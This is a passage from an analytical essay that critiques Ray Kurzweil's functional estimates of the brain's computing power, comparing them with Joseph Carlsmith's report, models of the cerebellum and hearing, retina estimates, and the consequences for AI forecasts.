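This is 33 times the published figure because, by Kurzweil's figures, the brain has about 33 times as many synapses per neuron as the simulation. It is also above the 10^16 that he adopted to be conservative. Some estimates put the brain's synapse count as high as 10^15, which would raise the result to 3.3 × 10^17.

Whether synapses are the right unit depends on which operations take up the program's running time. Kurzweil's 10^8 may well be a count of synapse updates, and if it is, he should have scaled it up by the number of synapses too.

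By the earlier operation counts, an efficient program, which handles a synapse only when a spike arrives, would need about 23,000 operations per second for each neuron and, if inputs fire 50 times a second, about 50 for each synapse. A brain of 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses would then need

2.3 × 10^15 + 5 × 10^15 = 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

Scaling the same operation counts by neurons alone gives about 2.5 × 10^15, so the brain's extra synapses raise the total by a factor of three rather than 33. Applying that factor to Kurzweil's 10^15 gives 3 × 10^15. If inputs fired only once a second on average, the extra synapses would barely raise the total. So 3.3 × 10^16 follows naturally from Kurzweil's numbers, but a well-written program of the same kind could need much less.

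### How much the multiplier changes the results

The table uses the same compute estimate for each region throughout, so the differences within each model come only from the choice of share. The mass figure for hearing is based on the assumption that the auditory cortex has an average density of neurons. In that case, it makes up about 0.6 percent of the cerebral cortex's mass. Herculano-Houzel puts the cerebral cortex at over 80 percent of the brain's mass, so the auditory cortex makes up about 0.5 percent of the brain.

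| Model | Basis for the share | Multiplier | Whole-brain figure (cps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing | Superior olive, by neurons | 1.8 million | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Hearing | All subcortical auditory nuclei, by neurons | 78,000 | 7.8 × 10^15 |
| Hearing | Subcortical nuclei and auditory cortex, by neurons | 830 | 8.3 × 10^13 |
| Hearing | Auditory cortex, by mass | 200 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Hearing | Kurzweil's published share | 1,000 | 10^14 |
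| Cerebellum | Neurons, as Kurzweil published it | 10 million | 10^15 |
| Cerebellum | Mass | 69 million | 6.9 × 10^15 |
| Cerebellum | Synapses | 330 million | 3.3 × 10^16 |

For hearing, the whole-brain estimate varies by a factor of about 2,100 across the three choices of region when their share of the brain is measured by neuron count. For the cerebellum, the choice of unit for measuring its share changes the estimate by a factor of up to 33. Kurzweil's margin of 10 to 100 times his two estimates would cover some of these alternatives but not the highest.

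The table also weakens his argument that similar answers from different regions corroborate the method. The published figures differ by a factor of ten. If he had measured both shares by mass, as Moravec did for the retina, the hearing figure would have fallen to 2 × 10^13 and the cerebellar figure would have risen to 6.9 × 10^15, about 350 times the hearing figure. Using the subcortical nuclei as the region for hearing and synapses as the unit for the cerebellum narrows the gap to a factor of four, but puts both figures around 10^16 instead of between 10^14 and 10^15.

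## Why the cost of a model is not the cost of the region's function

The choice of region share can change a whole-brain figure a thousandfold or more, but it leaves the cost of the regional program untouched. That cost is a separate source of error. Kurzweil's reasoning from a program to a brain has three premises:

1. The program does what the brain region does.
2. The program uses about as much computation as that job requires.
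3. The rest of the brain requires the same amount of computation per neuron, synapse or gram.

An estimate can fail before anyone scales it up, because the program may do less than the region does, or do it wastefully.

Not all of Kurzweil's uses of the figures require all three premises. He writes that 10^14 to 10^16 cps is "likely to be sufficient" to reproduce every brain region, and an inefficient program could support that claim as long as it performed the region's whole function. But he also predicts that by 2030 a thousand dollars' worth of computing will match about a thousand human brains, which also requires that the figure not be far too high.

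### What a program's cost can limit

Let N be the least computation with which any program could do everything the region does. Let n be the least with which any program could pass a chosen set of tests. Passing the tests is only part of the region's job, so n can't exceed N. If c is the computation that the actual program uses, then:

- if the program does everything the region does, N ≤ c;
- if the program only passes the tests, n ≤ c and n ≤ N.

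A program that performs a region's entire function sets an upper limit on the compute that function requires, though a more efficient program might need much less. A program that only passes tests of the function doesn't set this limit. Both the program and the full function need at least the minimum compute required to pass the tests, but either could need more than the other. Suppose a program uses 10^8 operations per second to pass tests that 10^5 would be enough to pass. The region's full function might require 10^7 if the tests covered most of it, or 10^10 if they covered very little. Leaving out functions makes the estimate too low, including unnecessary detail makes it too high, and the two errors would cancel only by chance.

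Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but the count doesn't show how few would do. A program that has passed a few tests is more like a bridge that only pedestrians have used. Its compute is enough to pass those tests, but may not be enough for everything the brain region does.

It is harder still to show that a program uses about as much computation as the job requires. Someone would have to prove that no program could do the job with much less, and usually the only evidence is that nobody has found one. Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain as a whole may not use much more computation than its tasks require,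 but Carlsmith did not investigate this. He also points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of neural activity, while a computer needs one operation. Seeing and moving are fairer tests, since the brain didn't evolve to multiply, but the example shows that brain activity is no general guide to how much computation a task requires.

### The region, the theory, the program and the tests

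It is easy to run together four different things when judging whether a program does what a region does.

| | Hearing | Cerebellum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The region's full function | Everything the pathway does for a listener, from locating a sound to following speech | Everything the tissue contributes to movement, and perhaps to thought and emotion |
| The theory | Physiologists' accounts of each cell type, with a scheme for comparing the ears | Marr and Albus's theory, as Mauk's group revised it |
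| The program | Watts's real-time software | The Texas simulation |
| The tests | Demonstrations, and checks by the scientists who studied each stage | Eyelid conditioning |

A model-of-a-model comparison checks a program against a theory of the region, or against a few measurements chosen on the basis of that theory. This is useful for finding programming mistakes, and it can also show that the theory explains what it was meant to explain. Mauk's group also confirmed new predictions in rabbits, which is evidence for its theory. But when the theory also guides the choice of tests, the tests tend to miss whatever the theory leaves out.

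Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A test with questions drawn only from the diary would not reveal this. In the same report, they criticise the lack of standard criteria for evaluating models in brain emulation, and call for tests of behaviour and of responses to controlled disturbances, in addition to predictions of neural activity. By that standard, the Texas group did better than most because it compared real and simulated lesions.

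Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of simulation is a strict test of whether a model does what a brain region does. One system simulates another if, given nearly the same starting state and the same series of inputs, it produces the same outputs to within a set tolerance. Nobody has run either of Kurzweil's two models on more than a small sample of the inputs its region receives.

Experimenters also can't look up the full function and write tests for it. Carlsmith points out that neuroscientists don't know what task most circuits perform, especially away from the senses and muscles. Even the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, is not purely visual. In mice, the animal's own movements predict some of its activity. In a study of 307 neurons from this area in monkeys, the picture on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing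 for only about half of the neurons.

More data may not be enough to fix this. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

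### A hundred elements that learn to blink

A much cheaper program than the Texas simulation can also learn a timed blink. It uses a tapped delay line, a chain of elements along which a signal travels at a fixed speed. When the tone starts, a pulse enters the chain and activates each of 100 elements in turn for 10 milliseconds, so the active element indicates how much time has passed, up to one second. Each element has a weight, and the program computes

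V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where x is 1 for the active element and 0 for the others. The eyelid closes when V exceeds a threshold.

When the puff arrives, the program raises the weights of the active element and of those active shortly before it. The increase falls off the longer ago an element was active, and all the increases shrink as V at the moment of the puff approaches 1. If the fall-off has a time constant of 50 milliseconds, an element that was active 50 milliseconds before the puff ends up with a weight of about 0.37. With a threshold of one third, the blink then begins 50 milliseconds before the puff, which protects the eye. If the tone comes without a puff, the program lowers all the weights by a fixed fraction, and after enough such trials the blink disappears.

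Each update takes 100 multiplications and about 100 additions. At 1,000 updates a second, that is 2 × 10^5 operations per second. Changing the weights adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per trial. If this program stands for the same patch of 10^4 neurons as the Texas simulation, Kurzweil's multiplier of ten million gives

2 × 10^5 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^12 operations per second

for the whole brain, instead of 10^15.

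The functional method scales a program's compute by the amount of tissue whose job the program does, not by the number of parts in the program. For example, Watts's software has no neurons, but Kurzweil scales it up by the number of neurons in the auditory cortex. So the program here shouldn't stand for 100 neurons just because it has 100 elements, which would give an estimate of 2 × 10^14.

John Desmond and John Moore published a model of this kind in 1988, in which the start and the end of the tone each set off activity in a delay line. Such models time the blink well. They also account for why rabbits trained with two different intervals produce a blink with two peaks, because training strengthens two separate groups of elements in the delay line.

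The simple version doesn't reproduce several other results. Rabbits can't learn to blink when the puff follows the tone by only 100 milliseconds, but a delay line learns that interval as easily as any other. An animal's timing becomes less precise at longer intervals, while the delay line is equally precise at every interval up to the length of its chain. Long extinction returns the delay line's weights almost to zero, so relearning takes as long as the original learning, whereas rabbits relearn faster. The delay line also has no counterpart to the deep nuclei, so it can't reproduce the early, badly timed blink that follows damage to the cerebellar cortex.

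The Texas simulation reproduces the failure at 100 milliseconds, the faster relearning and the early blink. These extra results don't seem to need 500 times as much computation. Mauk's own theory suggests a small addition, a single slowly changing weight on a direct route from the tone to the blink. The delay line would hold the blink back until the right moment. If extinction left most of that weight in place, relearning would be faster, and without the delay line the blink would come too early. Ten more operations per update would bring the total to 2.1 × 10^5. Nobody has shown that this version would match rabbits in detail, but the addition shows that the number of results a model reproduces is only loosely connected to the amount of computation it uses.

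The table applies the same multiplier to four programs that can all produce a blink at roughly the right time. The rat device is the cerebellar model that researchers tested on a chip, without its signal detection. The timer stores the interval from the last puff and counts milliseconds.

| Program | Operations per second | Multiplied by 10^7 | Results it reproduces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas simulation | 10^8 | 10^15 | Timing, extinction, failure at 100 ms, faster relearning, effects of lesions |
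| Delay line | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^12 | Timing, extinction, two-peaked blinks |
| Rat device | 10^4 | 10^11 | Rough timing, extinction |
| Timer | 2 × 10^3 | 2 × 10^10 | Timing only |

The blink timer's figure of 2 × 10^10 is not a credible estimate of the human brain's compute, because a patch of cerebellum does more than time a blink. The same objection applies to every row of the table, because each region does more than the model of it does.

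Kurzweil's own equivalence principle makes this difficulty worse for him. In discussing the limits of computation, he proposes that if two methods achieve the same result, the one that uses more computation should count as using only as much as the other. He uses this principle to rate the brain at 10^16 cps instead of 10^19. If the result is a well-timed blink, the Texas simulation counts as using only as much computation as the timer. He could correctly reply that the results aren't equivalent, since the simulation does more. But then the estimate depends on which results we count, and the relevant ones are everything the cerebellum does.

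### Two accounts of the cerebellum model

In chapter 3, Kurzweil describes all his regional estimates, including the one for the cerebellum, as made without "simulating each neuron and interneuronal connection". But in chapter 4 he correctly writes that the cerebellum model, unlike Watts's software, does reproduce each neuron and connection.

Kurzweil may have used "functional" to mean only that the model leaves out the complicated processes inside each neuron, which would remove most of the conflict. Elsewhere in chapter 4, he explains that regions that store skills in individual neurons and connections, such as the cerebellum, call for detailed cellular models, but that even these need far less computation than all the neural components would imply. On this reading, the cerebellar figure is a mechanistic estimate with very simple neurons. The estimate then depends on how much detail each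 neuron needs, a question the functional method was supposed to avoid.

Carlsmith gives the cost of several neuron models, and the Texas figure fits neatly among them.

| Model of one neuron | Operations per neuron per second | For 10^11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of an artificial neural network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Texas simulation, as Kurzweil counts it | 10^4 | 10^15 |
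| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking neuron, updated every 1 ms | 1.3 × 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| One-compartment neuron with voltage-controlled channels, updated every 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed cortical neuron | 10^10 | 10^21 |

The choice of neuron model changes the result by a factor of 100 million. The Texas program's success shows that simple neurons are enough for eyelid conditioning, but it is little evidence of which row applies to the rest of the brain.

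Carlsmith's survey lists the cerebellar figure among functional estimates, following Kurzweil's description. But the figure is itself based on neuron counts, so it is not an independent check on other estimates made that way.

### Carlsmith's assessment

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones, because he was unsure how much computation would fully replicate the functions. He was also unsure what the visual cortex is doing and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He examined only these two regions to keep the work manageable. He listed the auditory estimate in a short table of other functional estimates, which he did not vet but expected to have similar problems.

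Estimates of the compute needed to match the retina depend heavily on what one assumes the retina does. Moravec allowed 1,000 calculations per second for each of its million output cells, which he reckoned was enough to detect edges and motion. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict when these cells fire in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 operations per second per cell, which is 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling Moravec's figure up to the whole brain gives between 10^12 and 10^15 operations per second, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or something else. Scaling up the networks' figures gives between 10^16 and 10^20.

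Both kinds of error probably contribute to the gap. Moravec left out things the retina is now known to do, such as anticipating the path of a moving object, signaling when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusting to huge changes in brightness. Carlsmith doubts that such additions multiply the required compute by 10,000 or more, and suspects that the networks are larger than they need to be. But the networks also omit things. They take in small black-and-white images, and the one that needs less compute predicts the responses of salamander cells. The retina is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system, so a disagreement this large is a reason for caution about estimates for regions that researchers understand less well.

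For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started from an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations per second to label ten pictures a second. He then guessed what fraction of the visual cortex's capacity goes into comparable work, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to match people fully. His guesses led to whole-brain figures from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second, and he describes them as "very made-up". He worries that the first guess may not make sense, and compares it with asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow does some of a horse's work, but that work doesn't correspond to any fraction of the legs.

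The mechanistic method can go badly wrong too, and Carlsmith uses a graphics chip to show how. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one operation per transistor per cycle, and conclude that matching it takes

2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

The chip's actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Similarly, a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502 processor ran a thousand times slower than the original chip, on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster, so the overhead was roughly a million-fold.

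This is good support for Kurzweil's view that the detail inside neurons may not matter. He similarly argues that a few formulas can describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers, although the physics of each transistor is complicated. However, engineers can replace the transistors with a formula because they know the circuit multiplies. Carlsmith adds that a count of parts can also be too low if a model at that level wouldn't reproduce the system's performance at all.

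Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, mostly on mechanistic grounds. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10 percent. Kurzweil's figures are well inside the plausible range, but this has little to do with Watts's software, which Carlsmith did not assess. The estimate for a network of simple neurons would also be near 10^15 FLOP/s whether or not the network had learned to blink.

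### How later writers use the number

Since 2020, much of the discussion has started from Carlsmith's report or from synapse counts instead of from working models of brain regions. Some of it overlooks his distinction between how much computation is enough and how much the brain performs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, describes him as finding that 10^15 to 10^21 FLOPS occur in the brain. Carlsmith warned that his figures don't measure what is "equivalent" to the brain. The lower end of that range is his median for one kind of brain model, and the upper end is a level he thought unlikely to be necessary.

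*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) stays closer to Carlsmith's question. It adopts 10^15 FLOP/s as the amount needed to replicate the brain's competence in a brain-like way, after noting that neurons don't do arithmetic and that any conversion is awkward. But it uses the number as a guide to how much computation is enough for a human-level mind, whereas Carlsmith deliberately left out consciousness and counted only task performance.

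*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 but concludes that the question "has no canonical answer", because the result depends on which neural events one counts as operations. It uses 10^16 as a unit for comparing civilizations' computing power, and states that it is not claiming a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. The number can't be wrong when used only as a unit, but it also can't support a forecast.

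Functional reasoning is still a good rough check on extreme claims. Anders Sandberg used it that way in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), replying to an estimate by the physicist Lawrence Krauss that implied between 4 × 10^20 and 10^22 operations per second. Graphics chips running at around 10^11 operations per second could already transcribe speech fairly well. Sandberg conceded that this is a small part of what a brain does, but thought it could hardly be a hundred-billionth. His argument holds even if the assumptions are far off. If transcribing speech were 1 percent of the brain's work, and the software did only a thousandth of what people do when they listen, the result would be 10^16, still a million times below the higher figure. The check can rule out 10^22, but it is far too coarse to distinguish 10^14 from 10^16.

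### The artificial pancreas

Kurzweil anticipated some of these objections. His best analogy is the artificial pancreas, which was in trials when he wrote. It measures blood glucose and releases insulin to keep the level within a safe range. It doesn't simulate the pancreatic cells that make insulin, and he points out that there would be no reason to.

He is right, and the analogy shows that a replacement need not copy every cell. It works because doctors can state the cells' job in a sentence and measure success in a patient's blood without a theory of how the cells do it. For most brain regions, nobody can yet state the job that simply or measure success without such a theory.

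The device also does only part of the organ's work. If it performed 1,000 operations every five minutes, it would average about three per second. The cells it replaces make up 1 or 2 percent of the pancreas, so scaling up by mass would give a few hundred operations per second for the whole organ. But most of the pancreas makes digestive enzymes, which is work the device doesn't do. Even the device's main job turned out to be harder than the one-sentence description suggests. The first commercial automated insulin pumps, about a decade later, still needed their wearers to enter their meals. A healthy pancreas begins to respond before blood glucose rises, using signals from the nerves and the gut that the pumps didn't receive.

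### Agreement between the estimates

Kurzweil also relies on the agreement between his three regional estimates, which are about 10^14 from the retina, 10^14 from hearing and 10^15 from the cerebellum. Such agreement can be evidence, because if each estimate typically missed by a factor of 100, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, all three would fall within a factor of ten of one another only about one time in fifteen.

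The estimates come from separate research groups, but their errors aren't fully independent, because all three programs include only the functions that their designers knew about. If each program left out enough to make its estimate a hundred times too low, the three estimates would still agree, so comparing them can't reveal an error they share.

The computers of the time are another common influence. Researchers in the 1990s could only use programs their machines could run, so the calculation would have used a much simpler program for a region that really needed 10^14 operations per second. This may partly explain why the compute required by models of the retina has grown 10,000-fold since Moravec's first estimate. Hardware limits can't be the whole explanation for every task, since some recent programs need little compute.

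The agreement also depends on which estimates are included and how they are scaled. Moravec scaled by weight, while the other two figures are scaled by neuron count. By Carlsmith's conversion factors, scaling the retina by neuron count would give 10^12 to 10^13, so the three estimates would span a factor of 100 to 1,000. His table also includes two 2019 estimates by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler took a speech-recognition system that needs 10^9 FLOP/s, assumed that it does the work of at least 0.1 percent of the brain, and got 10^12. From a translation system he got 10^13. The speech system is assumed to represent the same share of the brain as Kurzweil's model of sound localization, but it needs a hundredth of the compute for an arguably harder task. With Drexler's figures and the newer retina models included, functional estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20.

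Many mechanistic estimates also fall near 10^15 or 10^16, but they may not provide independent support. Carlsmith notes that most of the published ones multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate, so if that approach is wrong, none of those is a good guide.

### The claim that errors cost only a few years

Finally, Kurzweil argues that precision hardly matters, because a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. At the pace computing has actually kept, the delay would be about thirteen years. Either way, the argument is sound for an error of that size, and it is fair to judge a forecast by its date rather than its intermediate steps.

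The errors could be larger, though. The delay line gives 2 × 10^12, while Kurzweil's upper bound for simulating the detail inside neurons is 10^19, which is five million times higher. Closing that gap would take about 22 doublings, or 22 years at one doubling a year and about 30 years at one every sixteen months. Both are longer than the forecast itself, which put brain-level hardware on a desk within fifteen years of the book's publication.

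The defence also implies that the regional models add little. If a thousandfold error is harmless, a reader could ignore Watts and the Texas group, guess 10^15 from a count of neurons, and reach nearly the same date.

The doubling time of computing power can convert an error in the amount of computation into a number of years, but it can't do the same for a gap in the software. A faster computer can run a larger program, but it can't supply a function that nobody has discovered. Kurzweil also uses Watts's model and the Texas simulation as two of his main examples of how researchers will learn to write the software, so any function missing from them weakens his forecast for software as well as his estimate for hardware.
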